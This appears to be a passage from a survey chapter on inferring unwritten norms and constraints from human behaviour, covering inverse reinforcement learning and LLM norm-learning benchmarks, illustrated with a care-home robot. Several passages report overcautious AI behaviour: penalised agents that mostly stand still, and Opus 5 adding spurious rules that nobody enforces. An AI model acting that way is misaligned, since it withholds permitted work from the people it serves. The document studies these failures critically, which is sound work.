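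*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method for this second case. It fixes the budget in advance and adjusts the costs until an agent that keeps within the budget behaves like the demonstrators. The paper applies the method to simulations and real highway driving scenarios. Driving illustrates unwritten rules better than an obstacle on the floor does. Liu and colleagues use the example of merging on a motorway, where the acceptable distance between cars shrinks in slow, heavy traffic and grows in bad weather.

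Some researchers use "soft constraint" in a different sense. *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (2021) gives each constraint a penalty, and the agent tries to keep the sum of its penalties low. That sum has no fixed limit, so an agent may break such a constraint on every trip if the benefit outweighs the penalty.

A budget lets the learner tolerate violations, but it limits only their average number. Staff may have crossed on those three trips because a resident was falling. A robot with the same budget could cross on whichever three trips save the most time, and its record would look as good as theirs. To learn the exception, the robot would need recordings that show the fall.

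### One set of limits for several errands

Recordings of a single errand usually fit many sets of limits. In the linen room example, the ten trips fit both a ban on the garden and free access to it. Liu and colleagues describe a cautious way to handle this, developed by Subramanian and colleagues. The designers choose a level of confidence, and the method returns a constraint that is, with that confidence, at least as strict as the true one. They can also use the method to tell when they have collected enough recordings.

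Another response is to watch people do different things. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multitask Demonstrations*, point out that a kitchen robot should not break plates whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Their method looks for limits that hold for every task. In the notation of the earlier example, the learner chooses one set C to maximise

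Σ log P(D_k | R_k, C)

where D_k is the set of recordings of errand k and R_k is the reward for that errand.

Suppose the next errand is to fetch washing from a line beyond the garden, and the model predicts that, without a ban, 60% of trips will cross the grass. If ten carers all go round by the road, their recordings are (1/0.4)¹⁰, or about 9,500, times as likely under a ban on the garden as without one. The ten linen trips were only twice as likely under the same ban. If one carer crosses the grass, a hard ban is ruled out for all errands. Designers who can collect only a few recordings should therefore choose errands that give people reasons to go to different places.

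Pooling recordings of different people works only if the same limits apply to all of them. If cleaners are allowed into rooms that carers with trays are not, a learner that pools their recordings would infer that everybody is allowed in.

### Is a separate constraint necessary?

Learning a constraint this way involves three nested problems: finding a cost function c, a weight λ large enough to keep the agent within its limits, and the best policy for the combined reward r − λc. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the weight is unnecessary. If the learner can choose any multiple of a cost function, it can include λ in c and learn r − c directly. This is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward, r, already known.

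Experiments on five simulated robots compared the standard constraint method, a version of Anwar and colleagues' algorithm, with a simpler one, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning with three technical improvements. The simpler method earned significantly more reward before the first violation, and it broke the limits less often on most measures. When 20%, 50% or 80% of the recordings contained violations, both methods kept their own violations near zero, but the simpler method's advantage in reward was statistically significant only at 20%.

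The comparison doesn't show what caused the gain, because the two programs also used different algorithms to train their policies. Results varied a lot between runs. Hugessen and colleagues say they cannot conclude that the simpler approach is better in all cases.

Liu and colleagues reply that a penalty and a ban learned from the same detours can lead to different choices in a new setting, as with the cleaning cart earlier. A penalty just large enough to explain the recorded detours becomes too small when the detour gets worse, while a ban still applies.

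Hugessen and colleagues disagree with Liu and colleagues less than it seems. They accept that the agent should treat the learned function as a constraint in a new task, with a new weight to enforce it, but they object to solving a constrained problem during learning. Liu and colleagues reply with an argument against carrying a fixed penalty into a new setting, which neither group recommends. Liu and colleagues also doubt that learning a reward first and turning it into a constraint afterwards is any easier overall. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took up the same question, so researchers did not regard it as settled.

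In practice, a designer should use whichever training method works and enforce the result as a constraint. Somebody still has to decide how much violation of that constraint is acceptable in the new setting, because recordings from the old one do not determine that.

### What avoidance does not reveal

All these methods depend on an accurate estimate of what people would do without the rule. In the first round of the linen room example, the evidence for a rule against crossing in front of the television depends entirely on the estimate that 40% of carers would otherwise go that way. If a thick carpet makes that route so slow for trolleys that only 5% would choose it even without a rule, then assuming the rule exists makes the ten recordings only 1.7 times as likely, instead of 165 times.

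Even an accurate estimate of a limit does not show whether it is a rule or a physical limit. Scobee and Sastry's example of a car includes both a legal speed limit and an engine too weak to accelerate faster than 4 m/s², and their method treats both as constraints. It would also infer a constraint if a carer avoided the stairs because she couldn't get her trolley up them.

Real prohibitions can also go unnoticed if people have no reason to break them. In one of Scobee and Sastry's simulations, agents travelled from the bottom left corner of a grid to the bottom right, and one of the true rules forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. The program never found this rule, because hardly any agent would have made that move anyway. Missing such a rule does no harm as long as the robot has the same tasks as the people it learned from, but a robot with a new task may have a reason to break it.

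Obligations are harder to learn, because a list of forbidden steps cannot directly express that someone must do something. Suppose carers have to wash their hands on the way from the kitchen to the sickroom, and the washbasin is down a side corridor, so nobody in the recordings takes the direct route. The program would probably forbid part of that route, and the robot would then make the detour past the washbasin without stopping to wash.

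Designers can turn some obligations into prohibitions by including past events in the robot's description of a situation. If the robot records whether a carer has washed, it can learn the rule against entering the sickroom with unwashed hands. But the designers must already know that washing matters. Scobee and Sastry suggest that their algorithm, which already keeps track of what has happened along each path, could be extended to rules about the order of actions.

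Rules that depend on who is present cause a similar problem. A list of forbidden squares could not express most of the norms that Li and colleagues wrote. Some reserve seats for one social group, so whether a square is forbidden can depend on who wants to sit there. Residents may also leave an armchair free for Mrs Jones when she is in the room but use it when she is away. A learner that records only positions will then conclude that anyone may sit there at any time.

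Recording who is in the room would solve this, but with ten residents, each present or absent, there are 1,024 combinations, and most of them will never appear in the recordings. A designer could record only whether the chair's usual occupant is there, but would first need to know that the chair has one. The other residents would reveal this by objecting when a newcomer sat down, but these methods learn only from the paths people take.

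## Having a language model infer a group's rules

A language model could learn to leave Mrs Jones's armchair free, because it can read the other residents' objections as well as a record of where people sat. It can also put the rule into words, so designers don't have to list candidate rules or forbidden squares in advance.

### From a record of events to a rule in words

The model learns at the time of use, through its prompt, and nobody retrains it. A program around the model repeats four steps:

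1. It gives the model a description of the situation, its errand, the last few events and the model's latest statement of the rule.
2. The model writes out its reasoning, chooses an action and states the rule again, with a confidence between 0 and 1.
3. The program carries out the action and shows the model what followed, including any sanction.
4. It puts the new statement of the rule into the next prompt.

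After a resident objects to somebody sitting in the armchair, for example, a robot might write "nobody may sit in the armchair", with a confidence of 0.6. If it later sees a visitor sit there undisturbed while Mrs Jones is out, it should change the rule to "keep the armchair free while Mrs Jones is in the room". Staff can read and correct such a rule, which is much harder with a neural network that only gives each step a score. But the model writes the confidence figure itself, and nothing ensures that it updates the figure by Bayes' rule.

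### Fifty arbitrary norms

Li and colleagues used this loop in NormGym, their simulated community. The newcomer enters a café with five to nine other agents, all of which follow scripts, including the one that breaks the norm. A red cross appears for one step over any agent that has just broken the norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm while running errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

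The four types of norm are access (for example, everyone must leave by the left door), procedure (agents may move only on even-numbered turns), queues, and allocation (each shirt colour has its own exit). An agent gains 10 points for reaching a goal and loses 20 for breaking the norm, so breaking it is never worthwhile.

After 200 steps, the program freezes the model's last statement of the rule. The model then has to act on that statement in six new trials, three in the café and three in another layout, such as a library or a post office, which makes 300 trials across the 50 norms. The shortest route always breaks the norm, so the newcomer can't comply just by heading straight for its goals. A trial counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals and never breaks the norm.

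| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success in a new layout | Goals reached in the café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| People (best result for each of 25 norms) | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 4%. The three leading models reached most of their goals, so the errands were not the main difficulty. Telling Sol the rule more than doubled its joint success, so most of its failures came from not knowing the rule. The small drop in performance in new layouts suggests the models had learned something more general than a safe path through one café.

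The ranking of the models is less certain. Opus 5 succeeded in 83 of the 150 café trials and Sol in 66, but the three trials for each norm used the same frozen rule, so they tended to succeed or fail together. The ranking also varied between families of norms, with Opus 5 far ahead on queues (66.7% against 20.8%) and Sol ahead on allocation (48.5% against 30.3%).

Fifty people each tried two norms, so about four people tried each norm, and the human figure of 88% counts only the best result for each. If each person had one attempt at a norm and a 41% chance of success, at least one of the four would succeed on 88% of the norms. The figure shows that people can solve these problems, which is all Li and colleagues intended, but not that an average person would beat Opus 5.

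For comparison, the researchers trained neural networks from scratch by trial and error, with a million steps for each norm. The two designs reached only 8.0% and 12.7% in the café. Without penalties for violations and collisions, the networks reached nearly all their goals there. With penalties, they spent more than half their steps waiting, presumably because standing still was the surest way to avoid a penalty. A care robot trained this way might never offend anyone but fail to do its tasks.

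### Which evidence changes a model's mind

Li and colleagues tracked the learning by having Sol score every statement of the rule, including its own, from 1 to 7. Human raters agreed with about 70% of a sample of these scores. The stronger models improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, although they kept breaking the norm and being penalised for it.

Their statements improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In the trial with the 173 ignored moves, Sol had inferred that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. The moves broke this supposed rule between step 40 and Sol's own penalty at step 96, and none drew a red cross. NormGym punishes every violation at once, so one such move was enough to refute the rule.

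This would be a serious weakness in a care home, because a robot that learns mainly from its own mistakes has to make them first, and the residents would bear the consequences. Most people in the same experiment said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own violations.

However, the prompts may explain part of the difference. The templates in the appendix show that the prompts describe the newcomer's own penalties in words and keep up to five older ones in its memory. Other agents' penalties appear only as red crosses in the current picture. The model could mention them in its reasoning, but the prompt keeps only the last ten steps of that reasoning. A fairer test would record everyone's penalties in the same way. This change would take little work, and designers of a real system should make it anyway.

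### Practice helps a small model a little

Li and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a particular kind of task. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They trained it on each family of norms separately, so every test norm resembled some of the norms used in training.

| Practice task | Accuracy on that task, before and after | Joint success with new norms |
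|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0% |
| Picking the norm from a list | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choosing a good action that the norm allows | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judging whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Choosing actions and judging moves | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model clearly learned the practice tasks, but this did little to help it find a new norm. With three trials for each of 17 norms, 13.7% is seven successes out of 51 and 3.9% is two, too few to be confident that combining the two tasks is the best kind of practice. The versions that improved had also started by imitating successful trials by other language models, while the version that only judged moves had not, so some of the gain may come from the imitation.

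Even after fine-tuning, the model hardly revised its beliefs when it saw how others behaved or what they were punished for. A larger model might benefit more from fine-tuning, but these experiments did not test that.

### A debate that shuts out rule-breakers

The newcomer in *Reading the Room* gets much vaguer feedback. It works on difficult multiple-choice questions with two established members of a community, all of them language models, and they compare answers and reasoning over several rounds. The two members follow a hidden norm in every message, such as including a lightning-bolt emoji or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's last message broke the norm, they reply only "No response." Otherwise they share their reasoning, which helps the newcomer, a small model, get more answers right.

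There are 48 such norms. The newcomer works through 50 questions, only watching at first and then taking part more and more often. When it is ignored, it can infer that something was wrong with its message, but not what. A red cross in NormGym is more informative because it appears right after a particular move.

A newcomer that simply had the last ten debates in its prompt hardly ever followed the norm, even when it ran on Claude Sonnet, a much stronger model. Its prompt didn't mention norms and only advised it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others avoided it. NormGym's prompts, by contrast, explicitly instruct the model to infer the group's norm. New colleagues don't usually get that instruction, so the newcomer's failure may be the more realistic result.

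The researchers then added a second model that rewrites the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They compared four designs for it.

| Design | What the second model does |
|---|---|
| Direct edit | Reads past conversations and rewrites the draft to match their style, without stating a rule |
| Infer and edit | Sums up the norm in a sentence or two, then rewrites the draft to fit |
| Contrastive | Compares members' messages with the newcomer's rejected ones, states a rule and checks it against later messages |
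| Theory of mind | Notes its own best guess and doubts, estimates what each member believes the norm to be, and combines these into a rule |

Direct editing was the most reliable method, with about 61% of messages following the norm on average. Inferring a rule before rewriting the messages worked about as well with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of the three models compared, at 63%, but the figure fell to 12% with GPT-5 Nano and 6% with Qwen3 8B. If the model states the rule wrongly, the error carries into every message it rewrites to fit that rule.

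Adding a further layer of beliefs about beliefs to the theory of mind design did not help much. With Qwen3 8B, the success rate on six of the norms rose from 20.0% to 21.1%, which is well within the margin of error.

Success also depended on the kind of norm. The average success rate was 61% for rules that needed only a small insertion, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase. It was 17% for rules about using a word an exact number of times, compared with 42% for rules that set only a minimum. Some of these failures probably aren't failures of inference, since a model may realise that "true" must appear exactly twice and then miscount. NormGym had no condition like Sol's, in which the model is told the rule, so the two kinds of failure are hard to separate.

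Other differences look arbitrary. With direct editing, Qwen3 8B followed a rule to begin messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time, but followed the same rule with "zorbax" only 2% of the time. The exact rates are also uncertain, because the rate for including a check mark is 79% in the paper's discussion of individual norms but 55% in the table beside it.

### Copying habits along with the norm

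Over-imitation means copying what a group happens to do along with what its norms require. If every carer knocks before entering a resident's room and one also hums while pouring the tea, a robot that learned to knock and to hum would be over-imitating. To test for this, *Reading the Room* gave individual group members harmless habits that the others did not enforce.

The newcomers copied these habits too. Designs that followed the norm more reliably also copied the habits more often, and many designs copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The contrastive and theory of mind designs, which take punishment into account as Hadfield recommends, copied somewhat less. Taking punishment into account therefore seems to reduce copying a little, but the design that ignored it still followed the norm most reliably.

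The models' written rules show the same confusion. In one case, where the norm was to include a lightning bolt, the model wrote that every message must contain a lightning bolt, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". In another, where the norm was to include a star, the model's rule mentioned only "velmish". More accurate descriptions of the norm were not associated with less copying.

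Copying everything is sensible when it has no drawback, because an extra star does no harm but leaving out the wrong thing means that nobody answers. To give copying a drawback, the researchers limited the newcomer to 200 words and gave the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet or setting out their reasoning in twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and the model that rewrote its messages had been told about the limit. Young children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a drawback.

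The models did not seem to copy selectively. Accuracy and norm-following fell steeply for nearly every design and model, and both fell by more than half with Gemma 4 31B. *Reading the Room* concludes that the models kept copying indiscriminately and ran out of room for the answer and the norm.

This is plausible, but the falls in performance are only indirect evidence of copying. The sonnets and numbered steps also filled the conversations the models had to learn from, which may have made a single emoji harder to notice. Counting how often the newcomers wrote sonnets would test for copying more directly.

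### Two verdicts on imitation

Li and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about copying. They took eight norms on which Sol had succeeded in every trial and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody punished. The habit was either leaving by the same door or pausing after every move, depending on the norm. Sol still succeeded in every trial for six of the eight norms. According to the main text, it never mistook the habit for the norm, so simple imitation does not explain its success.

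However, the appendix shows that Sol did worse on both norms that forbade a door. When the bottom door was forbidden, Sol took the others' pauses as evidence of rules about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door. The main text may mean only that Sol never wrote down "move once, then wait" as the norm, but the habit still affected the rule it learned.

The six perfect scores are also weaker evidence than they seem. The score counts violations and completed goals but not copied habits, so a newcomer that copied the pauses would still have passed, only more slowly. *Reading the Room* measured copying directly, at least when copying carried no penalty.

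Even without an added habit, the models in NormGym inferred many rules that did not exist. Opus 5 often finished with four or more rules for a single norm. Of all the rules it stated, 43% were spurious, and another 29% only repeated its instructions, such as avoiding collisions. For one queue norm, it described the queue correctly but added rules about leaving by a particular route and keeping clear of several areas. It still got the highest score, because a needless detour isn't a violation. Spurious rules would matter more in a care home, where staff would have to strike out a large part of the robot's list, and a robot that obeyed the whole list might avoid half the common room.

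The two studies' results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. A strong model can often find the norm when a sanction immediately follows the offending move, but it tends to add rules that nobody enforces. Weaker models that get only silence as feedback copy much of what they see. Neither study varied both the model and the feedback, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the difference. Hadfield co-wrote both papers, so neither is an independent check on the other.

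### How both studies simplify

Each community has one fixed norm, and a violation always brings a sanction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that real groups give noisier feedback and may have several norms that change over time. *Reading the Room* points out that a real group may take in several newcomers at once or may still be settling its norms. A model that already ignores compliant behaviour would have even less evidence to learn from in a group that often leaves violations unpunished.

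However, the arbitrary norms make the task harder than real life, where a model could guess many norms from general knowledge. The scores therefore measure how well models learn the most local and arbitrary rules, and a model that scores badly could still behave acceptably most of the time.

### Tests that resemble a workplace

*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examined how far AI benchmarks cover the organisational side of work. In one of its examples, a human resources employee has to determine some colleagues' official start dates after a merger. The calculation may be trivial, but the information is spread over a handbook, a merger agreement and several people, and some of it is confidential and some contradictory.

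Only 118 of 522 prominent benchmarks (23%) were claimed to include any of six such features of organisations, among them spread-out information and divided authority. Work with colleagues was almost absent. Authority usually appeared as a written policy, and spread-out information as documents that the model had to reconcile. Even among these 118 benchmarks, most would therefore reveal little about unwritten rules. The count is based on claims about what the benchmarks include, so the share that measures these features separately may be lower. Two of the four researchers work at Mercor, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers and may benefit from demand for new benchmarks.

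*The Agent's First Day* (Fu, Mei and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the conditions of a new job. It tests agents as interns in a simulated company called Trainee-Bench. The agent receives two to six tasks, some with deadlines, and has to search files or ask simulated colleagues for missing information. This includes passwords, manuals and instructions that a colleague gives only when asked. Finding this information takes some of the same skills as learning a group's norms, although none of it is a norm in the full sense. GLM-5 completed the most tasks in the main results, with 45%, but the paper's discussion describes Gemini-3-Flash as the best, with 35%.

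In the most relevant experiment, agents worked over two days. On the first day, they did a set of tasks, were told which steps they had missed, and wrote down lessons. On the second, they did tasks of the same kinds with different details. Their scores fell slightly, from 0.42 to 0.36 with GPT-4o and from 0.36 to 0.33 with DeepSeek-R1. They improved a little on hard tasks and got worse on easy ones. Fu and colleagues explain that an agent often failed at a different step on the second day, so its notes did not apply. A robot would have the same problem if it was reprimanded for crossing by the television on Sunday and wrote a rule that covered only Sundays.

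The changes are small enough to be chance, and both models are now old. Human help had a larger effect. On a group of hard tasks, hints written by people raised GPT-4o's score from 0.24 to 0.83, whereas repeated attempts to learn from its own experience added only 0.04. The hints included part of the solution, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But the result is consistent with Sol's large gain in NormGym from being told the rule. If staff can put a rule into words, telling the robot is much safer than letting it work the rule out.

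## Testing whether it is a rule, a habit, a preference or a mistake

Suppose the care home's robot has recorded staff taking the long way behind the armchairs on 97% of trips, and has inferred that nobody may cross in front of the television while it is on. The recordings would also fit a habit of going that way, a preference for passing the window, or a mistaken belief that a cable on the short way would catch the trolley's wheels.

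### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty does not go away with more data. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and it includes all the person's biases and errors. The learner sees only the resulting policy π, where

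p(R) = π

For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed policy. The learner is like someone who knows that two numbers add up to 12 and has to name one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further recordings could not help.

They give three pairs of planner and goal that fit any behaviour. Applied to the care home's staff, these are:

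| Planner | Goal | What this implies about staff |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate score | One point for doing whatever staff in fact do | They do exactly what they want, including the three crossings in 100 |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Minus one point for doing whatever staff in fact do | They want the opposite of everything they do, and fail every time |
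| Repeats a fixed pattern, whatever the goal | None | They act purely from habit |

Each pair predicts every trip correctly, and none allows for an ordinary mistake. The robot can call a crossing a mistake only if it already assumes that staff were trying to stay out of the residents' view. If it assumed they were trying to save time, the other 97 trips would be the mistakes.

Scientists often deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the goal. A program for any of the three pairs is only a few lines longer than a program for the behaviour itself, so hardly any explanation can be shorter. A sensible explanation must probably be longer, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, an irrelevant number changed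 how much people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine.

This last step is a conjecture, supported by argument but not proof. Even without it, reversing both the planner and the goal always gives an explanation of nearly the same length with the opposite goal, so the robot cannot use simplicity to tell whether staff want to spare the residents or annoy them.

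One of their examples is a poker hand. Alice holds a very strong hand, but Bob is playing so confidently that he might hold the only better one. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. Her call fits either of two explanations. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, based on his manner, that he has the better hand.

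Most people would guess that Alice wants the money. This guess relies on beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions. The assumptions can also mislead them. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people who watched a simulated agent learn a task inferred that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function did not include safety.

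Norms are in one way easier to identify than goals. The robot can observe whether residents object when somebody crosses, without having to infer what anyone wants. It still has to assume that a glare means disapproval, but that assumes much less than a full theory of human error. But the result applies fully when the robot has to decide whether a particular crossing was a violation, a mistake or a sensible exception.

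### Learning people's biases from data

One reply is to have the learner infer how a person plans as well as what they want. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner could tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier or later if it knew that people underestimate how long work takes, but not if it assumed that people choose rationally apart from random errors.

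Their method trains a neural network to imitate the person's planning and then searches for the goal that best explains the behaviour. To get round the impossibility result, they assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assume either that the learner knows the goal in some of the tasks or that the person is close to rational.

The test used 12 kinds of simulated demonstrator in small grid worlds. Some were short-sighted, some were overconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. The score is the reward a robot would earn by pursuing the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum.

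| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The demonstrator is perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| The demonstrator is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Biases learned, goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Biases learned, starting from a rational planner | 86.4% |
| Biases learned with no such start | 2.6% |

The bottom row is what one would expect from the theory. But this version was also the best at predicting what demonstrators would do in new grids. For perfectly rational demonstrators, it got 72.4% of actions right, compared with 63.6% for the version that started from a rational planner. A designer who chose between the two by their predictions would therefore have picked the version that had learned almost nothing about the goal.

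Learning the biases helped, but the neural network planned poorly. When the demonstrator was perfectly rational, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the reward and the learned ones about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the method would need better networks to be practical. They did not test it on real people, whose biases may also differ from one task to another.

### How wrong can the model of choice be?

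Every learner needs some assumption about how people choose, so it matters how accurate that assumption has to be. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard assumptions are wrong in most applications. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even with a correct assumption, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a term that depends on the state. For example, a learner could add 5 points for entering the lounge and subtract 5 for leaving it without changing the total for any trip through it. This ambiguity is fairly harmless because the same trips remain the best ones.

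Errors in the assumption itself can do more damage. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that when actions vary continuously, as with the angle of a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of choice can produce a very large error in the inferred goal. Their proof imagines a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but differs from it at precisely the recorded actions. They consider this unlikely in practice, and also prove a more hopeful result:

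expected squared error in the goal ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of choice

Here c measures how sharply people's choices depend on the goal. Under this bound, halving the error in the model halves the largest possible expected error in the goal. The result requires, roughly, that making an option better never makes people less likely to choose it. For example, somebody who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. Most of the biases tested met this condition, but a simple navigation problem violated it.

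Hong and colleagues then collected play from ten people in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. People tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner that assumed expert play misjudged where they were trying to land, and its estimate improved as its model of their play became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the goal was a single number, the position of the pad, and the researchers knew the right answer. In a care home, nobody could say how accurate the robot's model of the staff was, or whether the condition held. Hong and colleagues warn that if it doesn't hold, the inference may be badly wrong without anyone knowing.

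A learner can also misread behaviour by assuming the wrong kind of error. *Human irrationality* (2021) considers a walker who sees only a few steps ahead and heads for a small reward because a larger one is out of sight. A learner that assumes the walker saw both will conclude that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one. In the paper's simulations, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality did far more harm to the learner's conclusions than the irrationality itself, which sometimes made goals easier to infer.

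*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person had. In its example, a shopper chooses a pack of peanuts without noticing a cheaper pack on the next shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both may infer a taste for expensive peanuts. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst for their true goal among the options the robot assumes they had, and the robot learns the opposite of what they want. An agency carer who doesn't know about the way through the lounge could mislead the care robot in the same way.

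An easy improvement is to estimate how consistently people choose instead of assuming a fixed level in advance. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that this improved the inferred goals when simulated people with a bias compared pairs of options.

Imperfect assumptions can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how Google Maps researchers inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. But drivers mostly want to arrive, and Google could check its recommendations against the routes people took. For most unwritten rules, researchers have neither a known goal to start from nor a similar way to check their inferences.

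### People who look only a short way ahead

Most methods assume that people consider all the future consequences of an action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) lets the depth of planning vary from moment to moment. The program trains several policies that share one reward function but add up rewards over different numbers of steps. A separate network sets the weight of each policy in a given situation.

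The test used recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road on foot and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The table shows how often each method's top prediction matched what the person did.

| Method | Crossing the road | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Limited foresight | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

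Limited foresight clearly improves on the standard method's predictions, although behavioural cloning, which infers no goal, still predicts better. The inferred goals changed much less than the predictions did. Rewards from the limited-foresight and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, which is comparable to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Nobody knows these people's true reward functions, so it is unclear which estimate is closer.

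Kim and colleagues also compared inferred planning depth with questionnaire answers. More anxious people varied their planning depth less, but the relationship was no longer statistically significant after controlling for task performance. On the highway, a measure of how people's planning depth changed near other cars did not reproduce well between training runs. For now, a designer should not use inferred depth to decide that a particular employee failed to think ahead.

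### Demonstrators held back by their equipment

Sometimes a person knows what to do, but the equipment stops them from doing it well. *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a joystick that can move a robot arm along only some of its axes at a time. The operator has to keep switching modes, so the demonstration is slow and jerky even though the arm could move smoothly.

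The method ignores the operator's actions and learns how close each position is to the end of the task. A position n steps from the end gets a score of δⁿ, where δ is slightly below 1, and the robot earns a reward for moving to positions with higher scores. When the robot tries a shortcut between two positions that the method can score reliably, the method fills in scores for the positions between them. On a real robot arm, moving an object took 12 seconds with this method, compared with 100 seconds with behavioural cloning.

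The method assumes that the demonstrator reaches the right goal and that any detour is due to the equipment. That assumption is reasonable for a joystick, but it would make the method a poor way to learn norms. From recordings of the tray trips, the robot would learn that trays belong in the common room, discover that the short way is faster, and cross in front of the television. Designers can use such a method safely only if they identify the norms separately and impose them as constraints.

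### Tests that a designer can run

Each of these replies adds an assumption that the same recordings cannot confirm. A designer can learn more by changing the situation or collecting another kind of evidence. The table shows what each explanation of the staff's detour predicts.

| Test | Norm | Habit | Preference for the window | Mistake about the cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the long way much slower | Most staff still take it | They take it until they notice the delay | They stop when the delay outweighs the view | They still take it |
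| Turn the room round, so that the long way passes the screen | They switch to the other way | They keep to the old route | They keep to the window | They keep avoiding the cable |
| Record what follows a crossing | Residents object | Nobody minds | Nobody minds | Nobody minds |
| State the rule to staff | They recognise it | They have never thought about it | They mention the view | They mention the cable |

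Suppose that every extra 5 seconds of delay divides the odds of taking the long way by about 2.7. Staff who take it on 97% of trips when it adds 10 seconds would take it on only 37% when it adds 30. If they still take it on nearly every trip, a mild preference cannot be the reason, but a strong one could be, so this test is never enough alone. Designers can run it without inconveniencing anyone by comparing quiet afternoons with days when staff are in a hurry.

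Turning the room round separates the norm from the other explanations more clearly. The test can still fail if people misunderstand the new layout, so a designer should give staff a few days to get used to the room before counting their trips. Similarly, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) argues that an AI system's past behaviour leaves open what it believes about how its world works, and therefore what it will do when that world changes. Li and colleagues built both kinds of test into NormGym, which includes norm-breaking shortcuts and new layouts.

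Sanctions are the most direct evidence that a pattern is a norm, but their absence may mean little. If people object to 54% of violations, as they did in Milgram's study when one person cut into a waiting line, the chance that four violations in a row pass without comment is under 5%. If they object to only 5%, it takes 59 violations in a row for the chance to fall that low. A resident who objects after their view was blocked may only be defending a personal interest, while an objection from somebody who was not watching suggests a shared standard. Designers should observe crossings that happen anyway, or ask staff to stage a few with the home's agreement, rather than have the robot break suspected rules among frail residents.

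Another test checks whether the robot copies irrelevant habits or mistakes them for rules. The designer adds a habit unrelated to any norm to a copy of the recordings, such as carriers touching the door frame on the way in. After training on this copy, the robot should not touch the door frame or list doing so as a rule. The language models in *Reading the Room* would probably have failed, since they copied such habits freely. For the test to be fair, some carriers in the recordings must skip the habit without anyone objecting. If everyone always touches the frame, the recordings contain no evidence that touching it is optional.

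Asking members whether they recognise a rule is quick, but a plain yes is weak evidence. In the study by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, people accepted prohibitions from elsewhere almost as often as local ones (about 70% versus 80% of the time). On those figures, one yes multiplies the odds that a prohibition is real by only 1.14, and ten independent yeses multiply them by less than four. Asking members to choose between several versions of the rule, including a false one, and to say what would happen if somebody broke it is more informative. Members should also say what they think their colleagues expect, because people may follow a norm that most of them privately dislike.

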